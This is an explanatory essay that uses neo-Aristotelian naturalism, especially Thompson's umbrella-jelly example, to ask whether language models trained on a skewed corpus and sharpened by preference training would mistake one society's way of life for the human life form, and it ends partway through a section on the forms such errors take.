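# Skewed training data and an AI's natural history of human beings

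## What a natural history of human beings is

Neo-Aristotelian naturalism is the view in moral philosophy that a human being can be good in much the same way as an oak. As Parisa Moosavi puts it in *Neo-Aristotelian naturalism as ethical naturalism*, deep roots are good in an oak because they let it flourish as an oak, just as justice and benevolence are good in human beings because they let them flourish as human beings. Elizabeth Anscombe sketched a view of this kind in the 1950s. Rosalind Hursthouse developed it in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), and Philippa Foot gave it its best-known form in *Natural Goodness* (2001).

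If these philosophers are right, ethics rests on a correct account of how human beings live. An AI could try to write such an account, but it would have to work mainly from text. If most of that text came from a few languages and a narrow range of societies and classes, the AI might describe the way of life most common in the text as the way human beings live. These philosophers don't have a survey in mind, and whether the AI's mistake would matter morally depends on what sort of account they do mean.

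### The umbrella jelly

In *Apprehending Human Form*, a lecture published in 2004, the philosopher Michael Thompson imagines a jellyfish expert who visits a distant reef and finds a tiny, unfamiliar jelly. It has an unusually large number of secondary mouths, its tentacles are too short, and its bell (the upper part) is so thin that it spreads over the rest of the animal like an umbrella. At first the expert thinks the animal is deformed. Perhaps a pollutant in the water has spoiled the development of a cross jelly, a species the expert knows. But the expert then finds that the reef is full of these jellies, and so is a second reef many miles to the south, too far away for the same pollution to reach. Eventually the expert stops seeing them as deformed cross jellies, recognizes a species new to science, and names it the umbrella jelly.

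The first specimen has not changed in the meantime. It would be badly deformed if it were a cross jelly, but it is a sound umbrella jelly, except perhaps for a few broken tentacles. The expert could have measured every part of it correctly on the first day and still misjudged it by applying the standard for another kind of animal.

Thompson sorts what the expert comes to think into five types of judgment, which he letters A to E:

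- A, membership: this is an umbrella jelly.
- B, natural history: the umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles.
- C, description of an individual: this umbrella jelly is swimming upward.
- D, goodness or defect: this umbrella jelly is defective, in that it lacks a tentacle.
- E, general standard: an umbrella jelly is defective if it lacks a tentacle.

Type B, which matters most here, is what Thompson calls the natural-historical judgment. It takes forms such as "the S has F", "S's do F" or "this is how S's live". Its subject is the kind, not any one animal or collection of animals. It also uses the present tense in an unusual way. The expert says that the jelly in front of her was a polyp and will be a medusa (the adult, swimming stage). But when she describes the umbrella jelly as a kind, she says that it is first an egg, then a polyp, then a medusa, and she has no particular egg or year in mind.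 All the true judgments of this type about one kind of creature, taken as a connected system, make up its natural history.

Even describing an individual depends on that system. If the expert dissects a young medusa that never reproduced, she can identify its reproductive organs only because she knows what such parts do in umbrella jellies. She needs the same knowledge to tell a swimming jelly from one carried by a current, or a stroke of the bell from a flinch at a predator. Thompson, in *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*, adds the case of cell division, which is reproduction in a bacterium but growth or self-maintenance in a human being. A mistaken natural history can therefore mislead an observer about what an individual is doing, well before anyone judges it good or bad.

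### Why 144 is not a statistic

Thompson denies that "The umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles" is the result of a count, and he thinks 144 is probably not even the average. He is adapting a remark of Anscombe's about human teeth, which Foot also took up in *The Grammar of Goodness*, an interview with Alex Voorhoeve (2009). Foot pointed out that very few people actually have 32 teeth, so "Humans have 32 teeth" cannot mean that all or most humans do. It also means more than that some do.

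A true natural-historical judgment may describe something that almost never happens. According to its natural history, the umbrella jelly lays hundreds of eggs, and the egg develops into a polyp and the polyp into a medusa. Suppose that a medusa lays 500 eggs in its life and that the population neither grows nor shrinks. Then only one or two of the 500 can become egg-laying medusas themselves, and nearly all the others do not develop as the natural history describes. Thompson observes that if even a sizable share of eggs did, the seas would clog with jelly in a few generations.

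Such a judgment is true partly because of its place in a system where each judgment helps to explain others, usually by way of what a thing is for, and not because of how often it holds. Moosavi illustrates this with two of Foot's examples: the male peacock has a brightly coloured tail, and the blue tit has a patch of blue on its head. The sentences look alike, but the tail attracts mates, while the patch, as far as Foot knew, has no function in the bird's life. A peacock with a drab tail is therefore defective, but a blue tit without its patch is only unusual, even if every other blue tit has one.

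The naturalist still has to look at actual animals. Thompson stresses that the expert reaches all her judgments about the jelly, including the evaluative ones, by observing particular jellies on a couple of reefs.

### From description to standard

In *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, Micah Lott (2018) uses a simple example to show how a description of a species leads to a judgment about one of its members. The Asian elephant has four legs. Annie is an Asian elephant and has three. So Annie is missing a leg, and as an Asian elephant she is defective in that respect. The first premise would still be true if a disease took a leg from every living Asian elephant, and all of them would then be defective.

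For Thompson, type E judgments just transpose the natural history "into an evaluative key", without drawing on a separate list of values. People can also rate animals and plants by other standards. He mentions a dog that is badly deformed as a dog but wins prizes among St. Bernards, and a black pine that fails as a pine but succeeds as a bonsai. Those standards come from breeders and gardeners. The standard that matters here comes from the life of the creature itself, so anyone who misdescribes that life will get the standard wrong too.

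Many philosophers distrust the procedure. Moosavi describes critics who find its talk of purposes out of touch with evolutionary biology, though Foot had warned that she meant "function" in its everyday sense, not the biologist's. Sanford Levy (2009) complains that it is not completely clear how Foot derives goodness or defect from the description, even before she turns to morality. The worry about AI is conditional, so it does not depend on settling this dispute. If moral judgment does rest on a natural history of human beings, then it matters who writes that history and from what evidence.

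### Character, will and justice

Foot once opened a lecture by saying that moral philosophy should begin with plants. In the interview *Philippa Foot*, she told Rick Lewis that an owl that cannot see in the dark has defective eyes, while a human being who cannot has nothing wrong with him, because owls hunt at night and humans do not. Courage, she said, is to human beings what strong roots are to a plant. The range of things that can go well or badly is different in humans. She suggested to Voorhoeve that an animal with a taste for alcohol and a good supply would probably drink itself to death, whereas a human being can see what drink does and hold back. Humans can therefore have or lack temperance.

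On this account, vice is a natural defect of the will, a fault in what a person treats as a reason for acting. In Thompson's scheme, "she acted unjustly" is a judgment of type D, like "he is blind", and a basic principle of conduct is a judgment of type E. He uses this scheme to distinguish a charge of injustice, which means that a human will is working badly, from a charge of bad manners, which appeals to a convention. Hursthouse holds much the same position. She insists that human beings belong to the natural, biological order of living things, and she assesses character traits by how they serve four ends that she finds in the lives of social animals. It does not follow that the good person is the one who survives and breeds. Foot counted the inability to reproduce as a defect, but she denied that choosing to have no children is a defective choice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's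 *Philippa Foot* (2018) points out.

Foot's central case is justice. Her *Rationality and Goodness* (2004) calls people just in so far as they are disposed to keep contracts and respect the lives and property of others, and unjust when they lie, cheat or bear false witness. Humans need justice because they live by what other people do for them; a review of her book, Times Higher Education's *Reflecting in the house of moral mirrors*, quotes her comparing them to wolves that hunt in packs. To rely on one another, they need a way to bind each other's will, and promising provides one. They also need some rules to be strict. Society, she told Voorhoeve, depends on rules like not killing a person and taking their tools. It does not depend in the same way on nobody being annoyed, so there is no right not to be annoyed. A person without justice therefore lacks something that human life requires,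 just as the night-blind owl lacks something that an owl's life requires.

Foot could grant the obvious objection that a clever cheat may do very well, because her standard describes what creatures of a kind need and does not guarantee that meeting it will benefit them each time. She gives the example, which Lott discusses at length, of the swiftest deer, which is sound even though it runs ahead of the others into the hunter's trap. Her human example is a farm boy from the Sudetenland who in 1944 chose to be hanged rather than join the SS. She thought his choice both good and rational, though it served neither his interests nor his wish to live.

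Thompson adds a restriction that Foot did not spell out, which is that all this concerns only humans. Some intelligent Martians might have a sound practical reason in which justice played no part. Callicles and Thrasymachus, the characters in Plato who dismiss justice as mere convention, would then be right about Martians. A follower of Callicles could accept the five types of judgment and everything said about their logic, and still deny that justice belongs to human life. Only a true description of human life could refute him, and Thompson believes that humans know part of that description by being human rather than by observing humans.

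### Life form and form of life

An organism's life form is the kind of living thing it is, as described by how things of that kind live. Cross jelly is one life form and human being is another. A form of life, by contrast, is the shared practices of one society or culture. The two phrases are similar, and philosophers often swap them. For example, the article on Foot in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "form of life" for the species.

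Thompson argues that the power to learn a language is a product of evolution and belongs to human natural history. Particular languages, such as Finnish and Old Irish, are products of history in the ordinary sense. On this view, a person is missing something as a human being if they never learn any language, but not if they never learn Finnish.

With conduct the line is harder to see. That children are born helpless and that the old grow infirm and need help are, as Foot said to Julian Baggini, in *The Natural*, facts for all human beings. That a child grows up with two parents in a house of their own is a fact about certain societies. Yet "human children need years of care" and "human children grow up with their two parents" have exactly the same grammar. An inquirer who filed the second sentence under human natural history, and then met a child whose grandmother was raising her among a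 dozen cousins, would see roughly what the expert saw in the first umbrella jelly, a damaged specimen of a familiar kind. (The mistakes are not quite the same. The expert had the wrong species. This inquirer has the right species and has written one society's habits into the description of it.)

Voorhoeve asked Foot why the species should set the standard, when people who speak of a human "way of life" often mean that of a society. She answered that there are perhaps no strict boundaries here and that this is not very important. Some needs, such as courage in the face of danger and loss, are common to the species, and others vary with time and place. She told Lewis that nomads and city-dwellers need different things, so what is right in one society will often be wrong in another, although tormenting children for fun is a vice in any of them. Her answer is sensible, but it gives no rule for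 telling the common needs from the local ones. An inquirer who knows one society well and the rest by rumour probably needs such a rule, though someone who has lived among several peoples may manage without it.

### An inquirer that reads

A language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is in a stretch of text. It acquires this ability in pretraining, when developers run it over an enormous body of text called the training corpus. After each batch of guesses, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the words that actually came next slightly more probable. The model ends up with whatever patterns help to predict sentences about marriages and debts, without anyone programming in what a marriage or a debt is. A pretrained model only continues text, so developers train it further to turn it into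 an assistant. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, and further training makes answers of the preferred sort more likely. Their tastes therefore have some influence on what the assistant says, including what it says about human beings.

Suppose someone asks such a system for a natural history of humans, like the one the expert gave of the umbrella jelly. The system has had no childhood or family life. Many current models also learn from images and sound and can search the web, but most of their evidence about how people raise children, divide food or settle feuds is what somebody wrote down. In that respect, an AI is like the Martian Thompson imagines studying humanity from outside, except that a Martian could choose where to look. The jelly expert escaped her first error because more specimens kept turning up and she found a second reef, but a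 model in training has only the examples in its corpus.

The suspicion that it would mistake one form of life for the human life form is really an argument with several links, any of which might break:

1. Some groups of people supply much more of the corpus than their share of humanity. The gap between the two shares is the skew.
2. Training turns what is commonest in the corpus into what the model treats as the ordinary human case.
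3. A finished model, asked about "people" with no society named, therefore describes the groups that wrote the most.
4. The slant carries over into natural-historical judgments, even though these are not statistics.
5. There is a human life form for such judgments to get wrong, although humans live in so many ways. Some philosophers doubt it; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* records disagreement over whether "human nature" refers to anything at all.
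6. The faulty description produces a faulty standard, and with it parochial moral judgments, which hold everyone to one society's standard as if it were the human standard.

Even if all six links hold, we still wouldn't know whether better-chosen text could do for the model what the second reef did for the expert.

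## Whose lives get into the text

The argument starts from the skew in the training corpus. Before a model can learn anything from a person's life, somebody has to write about it and put the writing online, a program has to collect the page, and the developers have to keep it. Each stage leaves some people out, and they are largely the same people each time.

### People who never wrote

Human beings have existed for about 300,000 years, and the oldest known writing is a little over 5,000 years old, so for more than 98% of that time nobody wrote anything down. The share of all people who lived before writing is much smaller, because early populations were small. Writing also spread slowly. As late as 1800, most adults could not read, and many societies had no script.

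This matters mainly because natural-historical judgments aren't about any particular period, so a forager who lived 20,000 years ago is as good an example of the human life form as an accountant living today. We know about such foragers from their bones, tools and hearths. Our knowledge of more recent peoples without writing comes largely from outsiders such as missionaries, tax collectors and, later, anthropologists. These outsiders' records might help to fill the gap, but a tax collector's list of how much grain a village owed probably doesn't show who looked after the babies.

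Writers still take far more notice of some people than of others. Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, has entries on millions of people, and an entry may list the languages the person spoke or wrote. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) reports English for 29.8% of these people, German for 26.5% and Czech for 7.4%, but Bengali for 0.33%, Hindi for 0.17% and Swahili for 0.06%. Czech has about ten million speakers and Hindi has hundreds of millions, yet Czech is listed more than forty times as often. Some of that gap presumably comes from incomplete cataloguing, since an entry on a Hindi poet may leave the language blank. Women are scarce throughout, making up 18.1% of the people listed with German and 12.6% of those listed with Bengali.

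### Who is online

The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet and 2 billion are offline (ITU 2026). It has revised its 2025 estimates from 6 billion users and 2.2 billion people offline to 6.1 billion and 2.1 billion. In high-income countries 93% of people use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries. The rate is 82% in towns and 63% in the countryside. The gap between the sexes is smaller, with 79% of men and 74% of women online.

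Lack of mobile coverage explains little of why people are offline. About 97% of people live within reach of at least a 3G network, so at least seven in eight of those offline could connect if they had a device, the money and the skills. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of national income per person, about five times the world median.

These figures also overstate how many people the corpus represents, because a person who only watches videos counts as an internet user. Much of what people write goes into private messages, which web crawlers cannot read. So 76% is best treated as an upper limit on the share of living people who might have written something public online. The true share must be much lower, and would be hard to measure exactly.

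### What the crawler brings back

Developers rarely publish a full list of what they train on, so the best public stand-in is Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. Its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. A Mozilla Foundation study found that developers had trained at least 64% of 47 language models released between 2019 and 2023 on filtered versions of its pages. Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020.

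The crawler cannot fetch the whole web, so it gives priority to sites near the core of the network of links, and a site that few others link to is less likely to be included. Software then guesses the main language of each page. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) compares each language's share of the pages in a crawl from early 2026 with its number of first- and second-language speakers. The last column below converts these figures into pages per thousand speakers, for a crawl of two billion pages.

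| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages (%) | Pages per 1,000 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 10 | 1.15 | 2,300 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038 | 2,100 |
| Japanese | 125 | 5.72 | 920 |
| German | 135 | 5.98 | 890 |
| English | 1,500+ | 41.06 | 550 |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.66 | 170 |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10 | 110 |
| Chinese | 1,100 | 4.99 | 91 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 | 35 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049 | 12 |
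| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003 | 4.6 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 | 2.5 |

A later crawl, from July, has similar proportions. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that 40.58% of the crawl's pages are in English, 0.70% in Persian and 0.65% in Arabic.

English has by far the most pages, but Czech and Icelandic have many more per speaker, partly because so many people speak English as a second language. Icelandic has about 800 times as many pages per speaker as Tagalog. The pattern seems to reflect the dominance of rich countries with long habits of reading and writing more than the dominance of one language, so a developer who only cut the English share would leave most of the imbalance in place.

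The table exaggerates some of the gaps. Burkert and colleagues warn that the language software probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, which here would include Tamil. The software also recognizes only 160 of some 7,000 spoken languages. Language is also only a rough guide to which society a text describes. Tagalog scores so low because people in the Philippines do much of their online writing in English, so the corpus may well include accounts of Filipino childhoods among its English pages.

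Web addresses give another rough check, since some endings belong to a country or region. Common Crawl (2026) finds European endings on 29.70% of this year's pages, Asian ones on 8.89% and African ones on 0.61%. Africa has about twice as many people as Europe but about a fiftieth as many pages with regional endings. Another 44.95% of pages use .com or .net, which can be registered from anywhere. Some of these no doubt come from Africa, but a very disproportionate share would have to for the gap to close.

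### Half the web, or a fifth of it

The common claim that half the web is in English usually relies on the survey firm W3Techs, whose *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites in mid-August. OBDILCI, an observatory that studies languages on the internet, thinks this is about twice the true figure.

W3Techs and OBDILCI disagree mainly about what to count. Suppose a hotel in Lisbon publishes its website in Portuguese, Spanish and English. According to OBDILCI's *MAIN Project*, W3Techs would in effect record one English site, because its figures for other languages cover only sites with no English version. OBDILCI would count three versions, one of them English. It estimates that the sites W3Techs samples have about two language versions each. A hundred such sites would have two hundred versions, and if fifty were English,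 the English share would be 25%. OBDILCI's *MAIN PROJECT-ENGLISH@WEB* also suggests a smaller possible problem. About a fifth of the sites in the sample returned an error when OBDILCI tried them, and W3Techs may be counting some of the error messages as English.

OBDILCI's *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM* (2026) puts English at 20.08% of pages on the whole web and Chinese at 19.04%. Among the million most visited sites, Chinese falls to 2.77%. OBDILCI attributes this to a bias towards European languages in the ranking lists used to select those sites. It marks some of its own figures as estimates, so they also need some caution.

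If OBDILCI is roughly right that English accounts for 20% of web pages, English would be barely overrepresented on the web. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) puts English at 18% of the world's speakers. Most of the English surplus would then arise in the crawl, where English has about 41% of pages and Chinese about 5%. A developer could reduce that surplus by collecting the missing Chinese pages, which already exist. If W3Techs is nearer the truth, many of the missing pages were never written. In either case, the crawl that developers download has the same composition.

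But a model learns from words, and counting sites or pages doesn't show how many words they hold, because one page may be a short list and another a whole novel. Wilson and colleagues come closest to measuring volume. They examined the text datasets that developers share on the Hugging Face Hub, a public website. English-only datasets made up 57% of the volume, and multilingual datasets that include English made up another 30%. Nearly 8,000 languages appeared on the site, but 96% of them appeared only in multilingual datasets. On this site, at least, the data that developers prepare are more English than the crawl.

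### Which pages the developers keep

A raw crawl is full of spam, menus and broken text, so before training, developers score the pages with a "quality" filter and throw out those with low scores. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a simple classifier to distinguish ordinary crawled pages from a reference collection that included Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had recommended. The more a page resembled the reference collection, the more likely it was to be kept.

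Suchin Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt that filter and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. These articles made a good test because the writers were similar in age and doing the same kind of writing, and the school's postcode showed what sort of area they lived in. Articles from larger schools, and from richer, better educated and more urban areas, got higher scores. The filter's scores did not line up with factual reliability or literary acclaim, either of which might have justified the difference.

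That study covered one filter, now an old one, in one country. In *AboutMe*, Li Lucy and colleagues (2024) applied ten filters to 10.3 million pages on which website owners describe themselves, and identified the owners' interests, occupations and locations where they could. Some of the quality filters sorted pages largely by topic. Filters meant only to keep English text also missed English pages from some parts of the world. The example of the Filipino childhood written in English is therefore less reassuring, because the software has to recognize the kind of English on the page.

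Later multilingual projects filter some languages more strictly than others. *Apertus* (2025), an open language model, drew on FineWeb-2, a large collection of text in languages other than English. It used only the top-scoring 10% or 33% of documents in twenty well-supplied languages, among them Russian, Chinese, Arabic and Persian, and sampled at random in all the others. Developers can be this selective only where text is plentiful, so any preference for the prose of the well-off would mostly affect the big languages. The high school test would be a good way to find out whether the newer scores contain such a preference.

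For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled more than five million web pages and corrected for errors in the software that detects AI writing. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of crawlable pages contained text that an AI had written or edited. The share has grown by about eight percentage points a year since the start of 2025, and it is higher in English than in other languages. It ranges from 11.6% on the most central sites to 27.5% on those with the fewest important links, which include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and an Elks Lodge in Florida. On sites like these, people who are not professional writers describe what they do all day. When they let a chatbot write the description, the facts may still be theirs, but the assumptions about what a family business or a good neighbour is like may come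 from the chatbot. Developers also generate training text on purpose. Wilson and colleagues report that about 40% of the roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train the model Phi-4 came from other AI models.

### What goes without saying

Even if every person alive wrote one page of the corpus, it would give a strange picture of human life, because people do not write down what their readers already know. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called this reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). They counted phrases in a huge collection of web text and found that people were described as murdering several times as often as breathing. A program that estimated how often things happen from how often they are mentioned would rank murder as more common than breathing.

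A natural history of human beings consists largely of facts that people seldom have reason to tell one another. The jelly expert would put on the first page of her notes that human infants cannot feed themselves, or that people sleep lying down. People do sometimes state such facts in textbooks, children's books and advice to new parents. But these are unusual parts of the written record, and teachers and doctors in countries with large publishing industries write many of them.

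What readers already know also varies between societies. A novelist in Ohio does not explain that the young couple in her story live apart from their parents, but a travel writer from Ohio, staying with a family in Rajasthan, explains that the sons' wives have moved in with their husbands' parents. Both households get into the corpus, the first as background and the second as a custom of a named place. A program that collected only explicit statements would learn a great deal about Rajasthan and might overestimate how often people live that way. Language models also learn from the background, because they have to predict every word of the story. Reporting bias can therefore hide a dominant form of life or make it the default. We can't tell which happens by counting words, because it depends on what training does with the text.

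### Who takes part in experiments

A model could perhaps learn from psychology the obvious facts about people that novelists leave out. Psychologists aim to describe human beings in general, but they have mostly studied people near their own universities.

*The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), by Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan, uses the acronym WEIRD for the Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic people who make up most research samples. It cites Jeffrey Arnett's survey of leading American psychology journals from 2003 to 2007. Of the people studied, 96% lived in Western industrialized countries, which held 12% of the world's population, and 68% lived in the United States. When Arnett and others repeated the survey for 2014 to 2018, the American share had fallen only to a little over 60%.

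A narrow sample does no harm where people are alike, and in some respects they are. But Henrich and colleagues argued that WEIRD people are often at one end of the human range. One of their examples is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. In research from the 1960s, American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked equal, while San foragers in the Kalahari hardly saw the illusion. A textbook statement about what "people see" may therefore be true of only some people, even for something as basic as the length of a line.

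AI researchers have inherited these samples. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) introduces Centaur, a general language model trained further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out in English, with more than 60,000 participants and over 10 million choices. Centaur predicts participants' behavior better than most of the specialized theories Binz and colleagues compared it with. They acknowledge that the participants are heavily WEIRD. Centaur's success therefore shows that it can predict the sort of people who take part in these experiments, but we can't tell from Psych-101 how well it would predict a Kalahari forager.

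### Why more text does not cure the skew

The web is larger than any pollster's sample, but its size does not correct the skew in whose lives get into the text. Larger samples make polls more accurate when pollsters choose people at random, and nobody chose the people who write that way.

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng gave the exact arithmetic for the other case in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data* (2018). Take some trait that can be put as a number, such as how many people a person lives with. The error is the average among the people in the sample minus the average among everyone. Meng showed that

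error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the trait (how widely people vary in it), and ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the sample and having a high value of the trait.

To prove the formula, we give each person a marker R, which is 1 for people in the sample and 0 for the rest, and call the trait G. The sample average is the population average of R × G divided by f. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G divided by f. A covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations. Here that is ρ × σ × √(f(1 − f)), because R is 1 for a fraction f of people and so has standard deviation √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives the formula.

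If 1% of people are in the sample and ρ is 0.05, which most researchers would call negligible, then √(0.99/0.01) is about 9.95 and the error is 0.05 × 9.95 × σ, or about half a standard deviation. A random sample of n people typically misses by about σ/√n, which is half a standard deviation when n is 4. One percent of humanity is about 83 million people, so for this trait a sample of 83 million is about as accurate as a random sample of four. An analyst who treated the 83 million as a random sample would expect an error about 4,500 times smaller than the real one.

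A correlation of 0.05 is also easier to reach than it sounds. Suppose half of humanity has some custom, and people with the custom are three times as likely to be in the sample, 1.5% of them against 0.5% of the rest. That gives a ρ of almost exactly 0.05, and three quarters of the people in the sample will have the custom. ITU's figures show that people in high-income countries are nearly three times as likely to be online as people in low-income countries, even before any crawling or filtering. An even smaller correlation can skew a smaller sample. In a sample the size of Psych-101, a ρ of 0.001 would shift the average by more than a third of a standard deviation.

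Meng's formula depends on the number of people in the sample only through f, and it doesn't include how much they write, so another billion pages from the same writers would not change f. Adding new writers helps only if they differ from the old ones. Suppose one person in five follows some custom, but three in five of those who write do. If 1% of people write, the corpus will overstate how common the custom is by 40 percentage points. The error will be the same when 2% write if the new writers follow the custom at the same rate as the old ones, because ρ rises from about 0.10 to 0.14 and exactly cancels the gain from the larger f. Reweighting the groups, by contrast, acts on ρ directly.

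Meng's result is an identity, so it holds for any sample, however it was selected, and requires no bell curve or assumption about chance. It does need a definite population, so someone must decide whether to include everyone alive or everyone who has ever lived. It also assumes that each person has one value of the trait, reported correctly, and reporting bias violates this assumption. The simple form above counts each person in the sample once, although a newspaper columnist may fill thousands of pages of a corpus. Meng's fuller version allows for unequal weights. ρ cannot be calculated from the sample alone, because it depends on the people who are not in it. The values used here illustrate the arithmetic and are not measurements of any corpus.

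Skew does far more harm for some traits than for others. Nearly everyone has one heart, so σ is close to zero and even a terrible sample gives the right number. Who lives with whom, who raises the children and what a cousin may ask of you vary a great deal. They also vary with wealth and schooling, which affect who writes, so the corpus can give a badly wrong picture of the average human being on these matters. But a natural history is not a table of averages, as Thompson's example of the jelly with 144 tentacles was meant to show.

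## How training turns the commonest case into the human case

Whether a skewed corpus makes a model wrong depends on what training does with the skew. Where infants sleep is a good example, because parents everywhere have to decide it and societies differ in what they choose. Suppose there are only two societies. Writers in the first usually describe infants sleeping apart from their parents, in a cot or a room of their own, while writers in the second usually describe them sleeping beside their mothers. The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

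| | First society | Second society |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the text | 80% | 20% |
| Share of humanity | 15% | 85% |
| Share of its statements that have infants sleeping apart | 90% | 5% |

### What the next-word guess settles on

Suppose that in pretraining the model reaches the words "At night the baby sleeps". Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the words that actually came next. If a fraction p of the continuations are "apart" and the model gives "apart" a probability q, its average penalty is

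−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

This is smallest when q equals p. A model that was certain of "apart" would pay an infinite penalty the first time a baby in the corpus slept beside its mother. Training therefore pushes the model towards the frequencies of the corpus as a whole, which are a weighted average over the societies that wrote it:

p(x) = Σ w_c · p_c(x)

Here x is a piece of text, w_c is society c's share of the corpus, and p_c(x) is the probability that members of society c write x. For "apart" this gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73. If we weight the two societies by population instead, we get 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.05, or about 0.18.

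The unmarked case is a model's answer about "people" when nobody names a society. In this example, that answer is "apart" nearly three times in four, although 85% of humanity belongs to the society that hardly ever writes about it. The first society writes 80% of the text, but "apart" would be the more likely answer at any share above 53%.

A model close to the best possible predictor must stay close to the mixture. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. They prove that the model's chance differs from the target's by at most the square root of the model's excess penalty, which is its average penalty minus a perfect predictor's. Two statements drawn from our mixture match with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or about 0.61. Two answers from a model that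 always said "apart" would match with probability 1, so that model would have to be a noticeably bad predictor.

Strictly speaking, a model that gives 0.73 has made no mistake. It has correctly forecast what the next sentence in the corpus will be. The mistake comes when someone reads this forecast about sentences as a description of babies. (The figure of 0.18 isn't a count of babies either, since people don't write about everything they do.)

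### Raters who like the familiar

To train a model further on people's preferences, developers train a second program to predict how people will rate the model's responses. They then adjust the model to earn higher predicted ratings without moving it too far from where it began. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes models' responses less varied because raters prefer familiar text. They call this preference "typicality bias" and connect it with older findings in psychology that people like what they have met before and more readily believe what is easy to read.

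Their model of the process takes only a few lines. Suppose the rating of an answer y is its real merit plus a bonus for familiarity:

r(y) = merit(y) + α log p(y)

where p(y) is the probability the pretrained model gave the answer and α is the strength of the bias. Training maximizes the average rating minus β times a measure of drift from the pretrained model. The solution to that problem is well known: the new probability of y is proportional to p(y) × exp(r(y)/β). When we put in the rating, the familiarity bonus turns into an extra factor of p(y) raised to the power α/β, so the new probability is proportional to

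p(y)^γ × exp(merit(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If two answers have equal merit, the last factor cancels, and the new probability is the old one raised to a power and rescaled so that the total is 1. With a power of 3, the 0.73 for "apart" becomes 0.389 and the 0.27 for "beside the mother" becomes 0.020. After rescaling, "apart" has a probability of 0.95, so it is nearly the only answer given, even though about a quarter of the corpus contradicted it.

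The same arithmetic would also work against the first society. If we start from 0.18, the figure weighted by people, a power of 3 reduces "apart" to 0.01. Preference training of this kind exaggerates whichever answer is already ahead. A developer who corrected only the shares of text might therefore replace one society's default with another's, and the model would almost never describe infants sleeping in cots.

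*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias using HelpSteer, a public collection of answers that people rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues selected 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Within these pairs, raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from one pretrained model and 0.65 using those from another, each with a margin of about 0.07.

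That is good evidence that α is above zero, but not that the power is 3. Developers choose β themselves. The estimates of α are based on log-probability per token, so they can't be used directly in the formula for a long answer. Some of the effect may also come from quality that a correctness score doesn't measure, since a plainly worded answer is both more predictable and easier to use.

Other studies find a loss of variety but disagree about the stage of training at which it happens. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Liu traced it to preference training, and found that models kept their variety while they were only imitating example answers. After preference training, 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, drew answers that all meant much the same thing. This may not be a loss when a question has one right answer.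 The review of earlier work by Skobelev and colleagues reports more mixed results. In one experiment, preference training reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions, and some families of models lose most of their variety at the imitation stage.

A default can come from a few thousand documents. Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data (*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also describes their work). *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge, so models don't simply absorb the raters' taste.

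The narrowing is reversible, at least in small models. Skobelev and colleagues compared the answers of four such models that had already been through this later training with those of real respondents to three surveys, including the multi-country World Values Survey. In three of the four models, two answers to the same question typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did. After enough further training on the survey responses, all four came close to the human level. But a model can have the right amount of variety and still get the content wrong. Swapping our 0.73 and 0.27, for example, would leave a model's matching score unchanged, and a model fitted closely to a skewed set of respondents will reproduce the skew.

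### Not knowing, and leaving out

A model could fail in two ways here. It might contain no information about infants in the second society, and describe them wrongly even when a user names that society. In the formula, this is a wrong p_c. Or it might describe them correctly when asked, but still answer "babies sleep in cots" when the user names no society. In that case, every p_c may be right and the error comes from the formula's weights, with or without sharpening.

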